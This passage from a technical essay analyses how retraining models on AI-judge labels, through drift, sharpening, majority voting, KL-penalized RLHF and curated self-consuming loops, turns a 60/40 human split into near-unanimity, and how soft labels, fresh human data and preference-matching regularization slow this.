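average of p′(1 − p′) = p − [p² + p(1 − p)/k] = p(1 − p) × (1 − 1/k)

The expected share of A therefore stays at 60%, but on average the disagreement within the item, measured by p(1 − p), is multiplied by 1 − 1/k each round. With five labels per item, 80% of the disagreement remains after one round and 11% after ten.

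Across 1,000 items like the job question, ten rounds with five labels each would leave about 536 items with only A labels, 337 with only B labels, and 127 with some of each. The dataset would still be 60% A, but 87% of the items would look unanimous. Chance can also reverse an item's majority. In the first round alone, an item has a 32% chance of getting at least three B labels out of five.

Biologists call this process genetic drift. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, shows that retraining a model on samples of its predecessor's output follows the standard Wright–Fisher model, in which each generation is a random sample of the last. Diversity in that model is the chance that two random draws differ. For two labels, this chance is 2p(1 − p), and it shrinks by the same factor. *Structural Drift* (2010) describes drift as a random walk over the possible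 biases of a coin, which stops once the coin always lands on the same side.

A soft label records both probabilities, 60% for A and 40% for B. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is lowest when the next model also gives A 60%, so models that fit the labels exactly preserve the split over any number of rounds. They also preserve mistakes, so if the judge had wrongly given A 95%, every later model would too.

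The table shows how much of the original p(1 − p) remains, on average:

| Record for each item | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One sampled label | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Five sampled labels | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 100 sampled labels | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| Soft label | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Hard labels and single sampled labels both remove disagreement within an item. Single sampled labels still keep the dataset's overall 60/40 balance, while hard labels are always A.

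### How sharpening adds up

Sharpening is any step that moves a label distribution toward its modal answer. A simple way to model it is to multiply the judge's log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], by a factor a in every round:

log-odds after t rounds = aᵗ × original log-odds

A probability of 60% has log-odds of 0.405. If each round multiplies the log-odds by a = 1.5, they grow to 3.08 after five rounds, which is a probability of 96%.

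| Round | A's probability, a = 1.1 | A's probability, a = 1.5 | A's probability, a = 2 | Entropy, a = 1.5 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.97 |
| 1 | 61% | 65% | 69% | 0.94 |
| 2 | 62% | 71% | 84% | 0.86 |
| 3 | 63% | 80% | 96% | 0.73 |
| 4 | 64% | 89% | 99.8% | 0.51 |
| 5 | 66% | 96% | over 99.9% | 0.26 |

The loss starts slowly and then speeds up. At a factor of 1.5, the first round removes about 0.03 bits and the fifth removes 0.25, so a developer who tests only one round could dismiss the change as minor. Only an exact 50/50 split is stable, and even a 51% majority grows past 95% in the eleventh round.

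Unlike drift, sharpening always favors the answer that is already ahead, so it changes the balance of labels across the dataset as well as the spread within each item. Drift would eventually leave about 400 of the 1,000 items with only B labels, while sharpening would leave none.

### Where sharpening comes from

Developers can also set a temperature when they draw labels from a judge. The temperature divides the log-odds, as in temperature scaling, so a temperature of 0.67 is equivalent to a sharpening factor of 1.5. At a temperature of 0, the judge always gives its most likely answer, so the labels are hard.

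Majority votes over several samples also sharpen. If a developer draws three labels from the judge and records the majority, the record is A with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

A factor of 1.5 gives almost exactly the same result. With nine draws, A wins the vote 73% of the time. If each new model learns how often A wins the previous model's three-draw votes, A's probability reaches 97% after five rounds.

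*On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (2026) describes a training method that uses such votes as its answer key. A model answers each problem eight times, and the most common answer becomes the reference answer if enough attempts agree. In a check on 64 problems with known solutions, 94% met the agreement threshold, and the vote was correct on 87% of those. Voting makes sense there because each problem has a right answer. But if a developer drew eight labels for the job question and discarded 4–4 ties, A would win 77% of the untied votes.

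When several judges vote, the majority can also overrule a judge that noticed a difficulty. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested AI judges on fact-checking claims, with "conflicting" as one of the allowed verdicts. On 150 claims that the dataset marks as having conflicting evidence, a panel of three judges gave a one-sided verdict 28 times. In 13 of the 27 such cases where all three votes were available, one judge had declined to take a side. Recording a conflict whenever any judge reported one raised the share of conflicts caught from 77% to 89%, but lowered accuracy on claims with a clear verdict from 78% to 67%.

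Written reasoning can hide a judge's uncertainty even when the developer saves the judge's probabilities. In 279 responses from the open model gpt-oss-120b, Xu looked up the probability of the verdict when the model wrote it. The median was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998, so a soft label taken at that point is practically a hard label. The required format put the reasoning before the verdict, and by then the reasoning had already determined the answer.

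The judges could often recognize the conflict when asked about it separately. In a fresh conversation, Xu showed GPT-5.6 Terra the claims on which it had wrongly taken a side and asked only whether the evidence pointed both ways. It answered yes for 29 of 44 claims, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. Every yes came with quotations from both sides of the evidence. The developer could not have learned this from the probabilities attached to the original verdicts.

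A developer could recover the judge's uncertainty by running the reasoning many times and counting the verdicts. Each run would give one sampled label, and if 60% of the runs ended in A, their average would be an accurate soft label. However, reasoning may push the verdicts toward the answer the judge initially favored.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measured this tendency in six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4. The team had GPT-4o rate the belief expressed at each step of a model's reasoning, then fitted a line predicting each change in belief from the belief before it. For a rational reasoner the slope should be zero, because its starting belief alone should not predict which way it will change its mind. A positive slope means that reasoning tends to reinforce the initial lean.

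The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 setups in which a single model reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.103 per step on value-laden questions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, 0.086 on decisions to accept or reject academic papers, and 0.037 on forecasting. If beliefs of 50% did not change on average, a slope of 0.103 would move a 60% belief to 61% after one step and 66% after five. Near an even split, that is a sharpening factor of about 1.1 per step. Another model rated the beliefs expressed in the reasoning, so these figures are only a rough guide to how label probabilities would move. But they suggest sharpening is stronger on questions about values than on forecasting questions.

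Training a model to earn high rewards can also sharpen its answers, even if its labels were perfectly calibrated. A loss that gives extra weight to the majority label, like the one Chen and colleagues used, can have the same effect.

### What developers gain by keeping probabilities

Soft labels can improve accuracy, so a developer who doesn't care about minority judgments may still have reason to keep them. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared two ways to read an AI judge's output. If a judge rates an answer from 1 to 9, for example, the developer can take the most probable score (the mode) or the probability-weighted average (the mean). Across four judges and several ways of asking, the mean identified the answer people preferred more accurately than the mode did in 92 of 120 comparisons.

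Much of the mean's advantage over the mode came from ties. When GPT-4o scored answers separately, the mode gave both answers the same score in 17% of comparisons on one benchmark. In those cases the mean picked the right answer 72% of the time, because the probabilities contained a slight preference that the mode discarded.

Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before answering narrowed the distribution in every setting the team measured. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's separate scores on that benchmark fell from 0.103 to 0.039. When the team used the mean of the judges' scores, skipping the explanation gave higher accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. But when a judge had to pick the better of two answers instead of scoring them, reasoning usually helped, especially for the smaller models.

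These tests measured how often a judge picked the preferred answer, and the team excluded pairs on which people disagreed from the accuracy calculation for one of the two benchmarks. A higher score for the mean therefore doesn't show that it preserves disagreement.

Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, compared soft and hard labels with the votes of several people. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B, with extra reasoning turned off, estimated the probability of each label for news sentences and for comments that might be hateful. Wang and Li then made a hard label from each set of probabilities, so the two kinds of label differed only in form. The soft labels were closer to the human vote shares in all six comparisons. For news sentences, their average divergence from those shares was about half that of the hard labels. For comments, it was 9% to 23% smaller.

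But keeping the probabilities did not correct the models' biases. When the researchers used the labels to estimate things such as how opinion writing varies between left-leaning and centrist outlets, soft labels were more accurate in only five of nine comparisons. After a correction based on a few hundred human labels, they were more accurate in all nine.

Bai and colleagues also compared soft and hard labels qualitatively when they trained Anthropic's harmless assistants. When the feedback model chose without reasoning first, using its probabilities as soft labels gave much better results than using hard labels. They suspected this was because the probabilities were already fairly well calibrated.

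The team's 40–60% limit on probabilities after written reasoning would stop sharpening from accumulating if a developer applied it in every round. For example, if sharpening by a factor of 1.5 raised A from 60% to 65%, the limit would return it to 60% before the next round of training. But the limit would also remove certainty that was justified.

### Adding fresh human labels

New human labels can also stop the loss without hiding where people agree. Suppose that in each round the developer combines n labels sampled from the current model with m labels from newly chosen people. Gilestro derives the average diversity at which this process settles, as a share of the diversity among people:

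m(2n + m − 1) / (n + 2nm + m²)

With five AI labels and one new human label per item, 62.5% of the original diversity, p(1 − p), survives indefinitely. Without the human label, all of it would eventually disappear. When AI labels greatly outnumber human ones, the surviving fraction is close to 2m/(2m + 1), where m is the number of new human labels per item. One human label then preserves about two thirds of the diversity and ten preserve about 95%, almost regardless of how many AI labels the developer adds.

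But the number applies to each item, or to each group of items that the model treats as the same. Keeping one fresh label on each of 1,000 unrelated questions would take 1,000 human judgments per round. The calculation also assumes that models copy their labels without sharpening them.

Reusing the original human labels is cheaper, but its effect depends on their format. *CSRM-LLM* (2025) describes a system for matching products to online shoppers' searches. To reduce the influence of noisy human labels, the system trains over several rounds on a mix of hard human labels and soft labels from the previous model. But suppose a developer gave the two sources equal weight on the job question, and the only human label was one person's vote for A. A model that fit the mixed labels exactly would move A from 60% to 80% in the first round and to 90% in the second.

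If the human half of the mix were instead the full 60/40 split, it would keep the model close to that split. Even if the model's half were sharpened by a factor of 1.5 each round, A's probability would settle at about 67% instead of approaching 100%.

### When a model learns from similar items

A real model learns from similar items together instead of memorizing each one separately, which slows random drift. If it treats 100 pairs as the same question and each pair has five sampled labels, it effectively learns the answer from 500 labels. After ten rounds, about 98% of the original p(1 − p) would remain, compared with 11% if it learned each pair separately.

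This protection works well if people split the same way on all 100 pairs. Suppose instead that 65% of people prefer A on 90 of the pairs, but only 15% prefer it on the other ten, perhaps because those users mention a sick parent who depends on them. If the model misses that detail, it gives A the overall average of 60% on every pair, so on those ten it favors the answer that 85% of people reject. Even so, average entropy rises from 0.90 bits to 0.97, which makes the data seem to contain more disagreement than before.

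Researchers have studied this averaging in self-distillation, in which a model trains on the predictions of an earlier model with the same design. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, break a model's predictions down into a sum of simple patterns. Each round multiplies a pattern's contribution by

d / (c + d)

where d is larger for patterns that the training method favors, typically smoother and broader ones, and c depends on how closely the model must fit its labels. For example, with c = 1, a broad pattern with d = 9 keeps 90% of its strength per round, and a narrow one with d = 1 keeps 50%. After five rounds, 59% of the broad pattern remains but only 3% of the narrow one. In the actual theory, c changes between rounds, but the weaker patterns still shrink faster.

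The first few rounds can help by removing patterns that came from noise. Later rounds remove useful patterns too, until the predictions collapse to zero, which means no preference if +1 stands for A and −1 for B. In tests of image classifiers over more than ten rounds, accuracy on new images first rose and then fell. In the theoretical ideal case for soft labels, each model fits its predecessor's predictions exactly, so every round produces the same model.

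A reaction to one unusual detail is a narrow pattern, and so is a labeling error. Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, show how both disappear. They derive a formula for a model's prediction on one item after t rounds:

uᵗ × the item's own label + (vᵗ − uᵗ) × the average label of its group + (1 − vᵗ) × an even split

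Both u and v are between 0 and 1, and u is smaller than v, so the weight on the item's own label fades first. The prediction then depends mostly on the average of the item's group. Eventually every prediction approaches an even split. To get this formula, Jeong and Chung assume that training changes only the model's last layer, that all items in a group are equally similar, and that each label is equally common in the whole dataset. They also use a straight-line approximation of the step that turns scores into probabilities.

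Suppose 100 similar pairs have one human label each, 60 for A and 40 for B, and another 100 pairs lean the opposite way. With u = 0.5 and v = 0.95, the model's predictions for the first group would be:

| Rounds | Weight on own label | Weight on group average | A's probability if the label was A | A's probability if the label was B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 80% | 30% |
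| 2 | 25% | 65% | 69% | 44% |
| 3 | 13% | 73% | 64% | 51% |
| 5 | 3% | 74% | 59% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 60% | 56% | 56% |

After three rounds, A is the most likely answer on all 100 pairs. The 40 votes for B still lower A's probability across the group, but the model retains little information about which pairs received them. If the developer then switched to hard labels, all 40 votes would be lost.

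Jeong and Chung assume that every item has a true label, so in their setting this is a success. When they trained an image classifier on data with 80% of the labels wrong, accuracy rose from 42.7% for the first model to 45.3% for the fourth. Retraining on hard labels can also raise accuracy when the original labels contain errors. The formula treats a vote for B the same whether the voter misclicked or noticed the sick parent.

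Under both theories, repeated labeling ends in indecision, whereas sharpening ends in certainty. Real models can move in either direction. Gilestro trained small networks on their predecessors' output and found that the ones generating sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost diversity more slowly than drift predicts. An image generator instead concentrated on its most common outputs and went from thirty types of image to one within fifteen generations. These networks generated data rather than judging answers, so the experiment doesn't show which effect would dominate in an AI judge.

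The two effects can also compound. If a model first averages the ten unusual job questions with the other 90, it gives A 60% on all 100. Five rounds of sharpening by a factor of 1.5 would then raise that to 96%, even on the ten questions where only 15% of people prefer A.

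## How training the next labeler turns a slight lean into a firm preference

A model that copies soft labels exactly keeps a 60/40 split for any number of rounds. But developers often use preference labels to train a reward model, then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the labels, and it works the same way when an AI judge supplies them. It can turn a 60% lean toward A into a much firmer preference, even if every label is accurate.

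### One score per answer

A Bradley–Terry reward model gives each answer a single score, and it fits the 60/40 split on the job question with a score difference of 0.41. Two different groups could produce that split. In one, all ten people are nearly indifferent, and each would pick A six times out of ten. In the other, six people would always pick A and four would always pick B. The fitted scores are the same for both groups and contain no record of who dissented.

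The model's assumptions suit the first group better. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that Bradley–Terry treats a choice as a difference in scores plus random noise, with the same amount of noise for every answer. Even when a developer trains it on vote shares, it can express disagreement only by moving the two scores closer together. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a more general limit from earlier research, that comparisons between two answers can't identify the different types of rater in a group. Identifying them takes rankings of three or more answers.

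Adding a third answer can make even the vote shares impossible to fit. Suppose answer C tells the user to turn the job down. If 60% of people rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them C, B, A, all three pairs split 60/40. But with one score per answer, the gap between A and C has to equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. The best fit is 57% for A over B, 57% for B over C, and 63% for A over C.

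The scores also don't reflect how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024), cited in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), showed that Bradley–Terry training on raters with differing preferences amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others. Six people who slightly prefer A therefore outweigh four who strongly prefer B.

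### How confident reward models are on divided pairs

Score differences are a poor guide to which pairs divide people, as Zhang and colleagues found. The team also measured how confident reward models are on those pairs, using Bradley–Terry models built on Llama 3 8B. They trained one version on majority labels and another on every annotator's label, then measured how much probability each gave to whichever response it preferred:

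| How people judged the pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator rejected the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most annotators called a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Annotators disagreed | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

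On MultiPref, the models were about as confident on divided pairs as on agreed ones. Training on all the labels lowered their confidence by 13.5 points on divided pairs and 11.7 points on agreed ones. A probability of 66% may be reasonable for a pair on which labelers split three to one, but it is much too low for a pair on which everyone agreed. Like label smoothing, the extra labels made the models less certain everywhere instead of teaching them where people disagree.

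The models recognized when two responses were similarly good, but they missed conflict between people with strong preferences. Some of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, since only about 70 test pairs in each dataset had significant preferences in opposite directions.

Zhang and colleagues found much the same with a model that predicts HelpSteer2's five-point helpfulness scores directly. When the model was trained on majority labels, its scores for the two responses differed by 0.81 points on pairs where annotators agreed and 0.83 on pairs where they were most sharply divided. When it was trained on all labels, the differences were 0.68 and 0.69.

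### Predicting a range of scores

To fix this, the team modeled each answer's reward as a distribution, with a mean and a variance. The model can then predict how many annotators would call any two answers a tie, slightly prefer one, or significantly prefer one. A score difference below 0.5 counts as a tie, and one of 1.5 or more counts as a significant preference.

Suppose A leads B by 0.5 points on average. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 48% of annotators will call a tie and only 2% will prefer B. If the average lead is the same but the standard deviation is 3, the pair is contested, and the model predicts that 37% will significantly prefer A and 25% will significantly prefer B.

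On MultiPref, this raised the AUROC for spotting sharply divided pairs by 0.16, from 0.458 for the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels to 0.615, with no loss of accuracy in predicting annotators' choices. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicts the share of annotators giving each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648, also 0.16 above Bradley–Terry, though it was slightly less accurate. These gains are useful, but a model with an AUROC of 0.615 still ranks a divided pair below an agreed one almost four times in ten.

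Zhang and colleagues used the HelpSteer2 model to search for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. Of the 50 prompts the model rated most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing. The judge preferred the complying response in all 21.

Variance is difficult to learn from comparisons alone because, as Fang and colleagues prove, multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. They fix the scale by adding two yes-or-no labels for each answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. For example, if the thresholds are −1 and 1, and an answer has an 84% chance of passing the first and a 50% chance of passing the second, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation 2.

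A reward model trained on MultiPref with threshold labels from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 80.4% on RewardBench, while a Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares scored 71.7%. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the threshold-label model scored 58.2%, slightly below the Bradley–Terry model's 59.3%. The threshold labels came from a single AI score for each answer, so they contain no direct information about how people disagree over it.

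A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it can't represent readers who split between loving an answer and hating it. The diffusion model from Wang and colleagues can, because it repeatedly turns random noise into possible scores, which can form several peaks. When the team compared these scores with repeated human ratings, the scores had more distinct peaks on responses that raters disagreed about more.

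Standard training still needs one number per answer, so Wang and colleagues usually average the scores, which hides the peaks again. Fang and colleagues also tried using a low percentile of the predicted scores. This helped select answers that another reward model rated highly, but it penalizes answers that people disagree about. If A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, its 10th percentile is −1.6. A would lose to an answer with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, whose 10th percentile is 0.2.

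### How training for reward strengthens a lean

If developers trained a language model only to maximize its score, it would always give the best-scoring answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a 51/49 split in preferences would then become 100/0.

Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. The training goal is to maximize

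average reward − β × KL(new model‖reference model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model chooses only between A and B. Moving a little probability from B to A changes the average reward in proportion to the score difference, and changes the penalty in proportion to how far the log-odds have moved from the reference. At the optimum these two effects cancel:

new log-odds = reference log-odds + (score of A − score of B) / β

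If β is 1 and both the reference model and the reward model represent a 60/40 split, each contributes 0.405. The total is 0.811, which is a probability of 69%. Multiplying the probabilities gives the same result:

(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.69

Xiao and colleagues call this algorithmic bias, because it remains even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. With β at 1, the new model matches the reward model's split only if the reference model gives both answers equal probability. The bias can also favor the minority's answer. If the reference model gives A a 30% probability, the new model gives it 39%, although 60% of people prefer A.

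Adding the log-odds would make sense if the job question had one correct answer and the two models provided independent evidence about it. In that case, two models that each put A at 60% would justify a belief of 69%. But on a contested question, both 60% figures may describe the same population, in which case combining them counts the majority twice.

Developers usually set β far below 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.1, the score difference counts ten times as much as at 1, so an 80/20 split becomes 99.9999% for the majority answer even if the reference model is neutral. On the job question, with a 60/40 reference model, A would reach 98.9%. The same optimum applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on preference pairs without a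 separate reward model.

A strong penalty doesn't preserve a minority answer that the reference model no longer produces. If the reference model gives B zero probability, no finite reward can raise it. Xiao and colleagues call it preference collapse when the minority preference is virtually disregarded after training. They compared the probabilities that two reference models, based on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, gave to pairs of their own responses. One response was often overwhelmingly more likely than the other, while the reward models' preferences were much more evenly spread.

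Xiao and colleagues suspect that much of the imbalance they saw comes from differences in the length of the answers rather than from opinions. A model writes a text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and the probability of the text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of one half, an answer with ten extra tokens is about a thousand times less likely. The reward still has to overcome the imbalance before the model's output can match people's preferences.

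### Preference-matching regularization

Xiao and colleagues looked for a replacement for the KL penalty that would make the model's probabilities match the reward model's. Up to terms that don't affect the optimum, only one formula works, which is to reward the model for the entropy of its answers:

average reward + entropy of the model's answers

The optimal log-odds are then simply the score difference. A difference of 0.405 gives a 60/40 split, whatever the reference model prefers.

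This result holds only if the reward model faithfully represents what people prefer, its scores keep their original scale (a β of 1), training finds the exact optimum, and the model can represent any distribution of answers. Xiao and colleagues want the match only on questions of opinion, because matching people on arithmetic would mean getting sums wrong as often as they do.

The basic method failed on real text because almost all possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and the entropy term rewards variety among them too. With OPT-1.3B, perplexity rose from about 7 to 2,344. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable to a model, which is often a sign of poor writing. The revised method therefore limits the entropy reward to answers that have a high enough probability under the reference model and keeps a KL-style penalty for the rest.

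This conditional version produced readable text. The team measured how far each model was from its reward model by calculating the KL divergence between their preferences on pairs of answers. For Llama-2-7B, the divergence fell from 2.23 under standard training to 1.57 under the conditional version with β at 1, and from 1.53 to 1.33 with β at 0.1. For OPT-1.3B, it fell from 1.16 to 0.68 with β at 0.1.

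These models were still far from matching their reward models. For comparison, a model that is certain of an answer to which the reward model gives only 21% has a divergence of 1.57. The changes also had drawbacks. With β at 1, the Llama model's perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6, and its answers more than doubled in length. Its measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so its answers had not become more varied. The team compared the models only with their reward models, not with individual human votes.

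Slocum and colleagues take a related approach that keeps some influence from the reference model. They separately weight the two parts of the KL penalty, a reward for varied answers and a penalty for answers that are unlikely under the reference model. With a weight of 1 on variety and 0.1 on the reference model, the job question would settle at 61% for A instead of 98.9%.

In tests with Mistral-7B, Slocum and colleagues' method produced more varied answers at a given quality than raising DPO's sampling temperature did. It also solved about 10% more of the hardest grade-school math problems than DPO when each model had 128 attempts. But DPO did better on easy and medium problems, and quality fell when they put too much weight on variety. They suggest that noisy labels are one reason, because extra weight on the majority helps remove errors.

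### What happens over several rounds

Suppose the developer repeats standard training with β at 1, using each new model as the next reference. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) shows that the effects of the reward then accumulate. The calculations below illustrate this with the job question.

If new people judge the pair in every round, the reward stays at 60/40 and adds the same amount each time:

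log-odds after t rounds = starting log-odds + 0.405 × t

If the latest model supplies soft labels instead, and a new reward model fits them exactly, the score difference equals that model's own log-odds. Training adds them to the reference model's log-odds, which are the same, so the total doubles:

log-odds after t rounds = 2ᵗ × starting log-odds

The table shows A's probability when the first model gives it 60%, as people do, and when the first model wrongly gives it 30%:

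| Round | Start at 60%, people label | Start at 60%, model labels | Start at 30%, people label | Start at 30%, model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 69% | 69% | 39% | 16% |
| 2 | 77% | 84% | 49% | 3% |
| 3 | 84% | 96% | 59% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 88% | 99.8% | 68% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 92% | over 99.9% | 76% | under 0.1% |

New human labels correct a model that starts out favoring the minority answer, but they don't preserve the minority's share. After five rounds, the model's preference for A has reached 92%, even though 40% of people chose B every time. New human labels preserve disagreement when models copy the labels they are given, but push models further toward the majority in every round when they train for reward. Preference-matching regularization would avoid this if its conditions held, because a reward reflecting a 60/40 split would produce a model with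 the same split in every round.

When the model supplies the labels, its initial lean determines the outcome. A model that starts at 30% for A ends up almost certain of B, which most people rejected. The first round may not show this, because from a 60% start, human and model labels both lead to 69%.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) analyzes a version of this process without a separate reward model, in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. With a KL penalty of weight β, one round multiplies the log-odds by 1 + 1/β, which is 2 when β is 1, 11 when it is 0.1, and 1.1 when it is 10. This sharpens the model's preferences by a constant factor, like drawing labels at a low temperature.

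*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) cites analyses suggesting that models' gains in reasoning from reinforcement learning resemble such sharpening. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that with a fixed reward, exact updates bring the average reward ever closer to its maximum, with a gap of at most a constant divided by t after t rounds. On a math problem, a model that reaches the maximum finds the answer, but on the job question it always chooses A, so the average reward rises as B disappears.

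### Where real training differs

Real training doesn't match several of the table's assumptions, including that each model becomes the next reference. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), every round starts from the same fine-tuned model, and the penalty limits how far the new model moves from it. Under this setup, with human labels and β at 1, A would stay at 69% instead of climbing to 92%. With labels from the latest model, A would still climb to 92% after five rounds, because the labels become more one-sided. If β were 2, A would level off at 69% even with these model labels.

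Training also rarely reaches the exact optimum. Developers often stop early, which Xiao and colleagues say reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the training objective is still biased. However, the usual values of β are so low that most of the shift in the table would happen in a single round if training did reach the optimum.

The reward may also change, even when people provide the labels. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) studies a loop in which developers alternate between updating the reward model and the language model. The language model's answers influence what the next reward model learns, and the paper attributes collapse to training that ignores this influence. In such a loop, the score difference between A and B could grow, shrink or reverse from one round to the next.

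The calculation also treats the probability of writing an answer as the probability of preferring it. A chatbot that almost always writes recommendations might still choose a list of questions when a developer asks it which of the two is better. Its lean as a labeler would then grow more slowly than its lean as a writer. But if the developer trains the judge itself by rewarding it for choosing the label most people chose, the label is the answer, so the formula applies directly.

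## How selecting generated answers removes minority options

An AI judge can choose only from the answers it is given, even if it correctly estimates that people split 60/40 on the job question. Those answers come from a model that developers trained on earlier choices. If that model no longer writes lists of questions, every candidate is a recommendation, and even a judge that would rate B much higher has to pick a recommendation.

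The risk of missing an answer grows quickly as the answer becomes rarer. If a model writes B 40% of the time, a set of four answers has a 13% chance of containing no B. That chance rises to 66% if the model writes B 10% of the time, and to 96% if it writes B 1% of the time. Curation, the choice of which generated answers to keep as training data for the next model, can therefore remove an option without anyone mislabeling anything.

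### One reward, applied every round

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens if generative models are repeatedly retrained on those of their outputs that people prefer. One of their examples is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each prompt. Users enlarge the one they like, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects only the enlarged pictures.

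In their version of the loop, the current model generates K answers and a person or judge selects one of them:

probability of selecting an answer = e^(its reward) / sum of e^(reward) over all K answers

For two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The developer then trains the next model on the selected answers alone. When K is large, the sum hardly varies from one set of candidates to the next, and the update becomes

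new probability = old probability × e^(reward) / average of e^(reward)

Dividing by the average keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Apart from this rescaling, after t rounds each answer's original probability has been multiplied by e^(reward) t times. KL-penalized training with β = 1/t would produce the same model in one step, so ten rounds of curation have the same effect as training once with β = 0.1.

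On the job question, A therefore rises as fast as in repeated KL-penalized training with new human labels and β = 1, reaching 69% after one round. It rises slightly more slowly with fewer candidates, reaching 67% with four and 65% with two.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^(reward) keeps rising until the variance of e^(reward) reaches zero. In the end, only the answers tied for the highest reward remain, in their original proportions to one another. Any answer with a lower reward disappears, including B.

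The team tested this with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, the generator made 50,000 images and the team kept 2,500 for retraining. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the generator collapsed within ten rounds toward making only airplanes.

In another test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it recognized. This reward was not designed to favor any class, but the classes still became increasingly unequal because the classifier is more confident about some than others. An AI judge that scores familiar kinds of answers more confidently could narrow a dataset in the same way.

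### Mixing in human data

Adding human-made data in every round keeps minority answers from disappearing. If a fraction α of the training data comes from people, an answer's share can never fall below α times its share in the human data. For example, if one tenth of the training data comes from people and B makes up 40% of that tenth, B's share stays at 4% or more.

For large K, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, derive the level at which each answer settles:

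share = α × human share / (1 − (1 − α) × e^(reward) / average of e^(reward))

On the job question, B settles at 32% if half the data is human, 11% if a tenth is, and about 1% if a hundredth is. Mixing in human data doesn't protect this minority answer if earlier filtering has already removed it from that data.

For smaller K, Zhao and colleagues prove that the loop settles at one result, whatever the starting model, if the share of human data exceeds (K − 1)/K. That is 50% for pairs and 75% for sets of four. It is not known whether the loop always settles with less human data. In practice, it can be stable under weaker conditions than the proofs require. When Ferbach and colleagues used real photographs for two thirds of the data, the ten classes stayed roughly equal while the average reward rose and then leveled off.

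Zhao and colleagues also allowed raters to differ by adding random variation to each candidate's reward. Without human data, the loop still collapsed onto the answers with the highest average of e^(reward). The variation is independent for each candidate, so it averages out. Someone who dislikes unsolicited advice would instead mark down every recommendation in the set.

### Letting each group select separately

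Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) model this second kind of disagreement in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*. For each selection, the developer picks one of two groups at random, the first with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, and that group's reward applies to the whole set of candidates.

Suppose six of ten people always choose A and the other four always choose B. If every set of generated answers contains both, 60% of the selections are A, however often the current model writes each one. The next model therefore writes A 60% of the time, and so does every model after it. If the developer instead averaged everyone's scores before selecting, and all ten felt equally strongly, A would score higher and its share would grow in every round.

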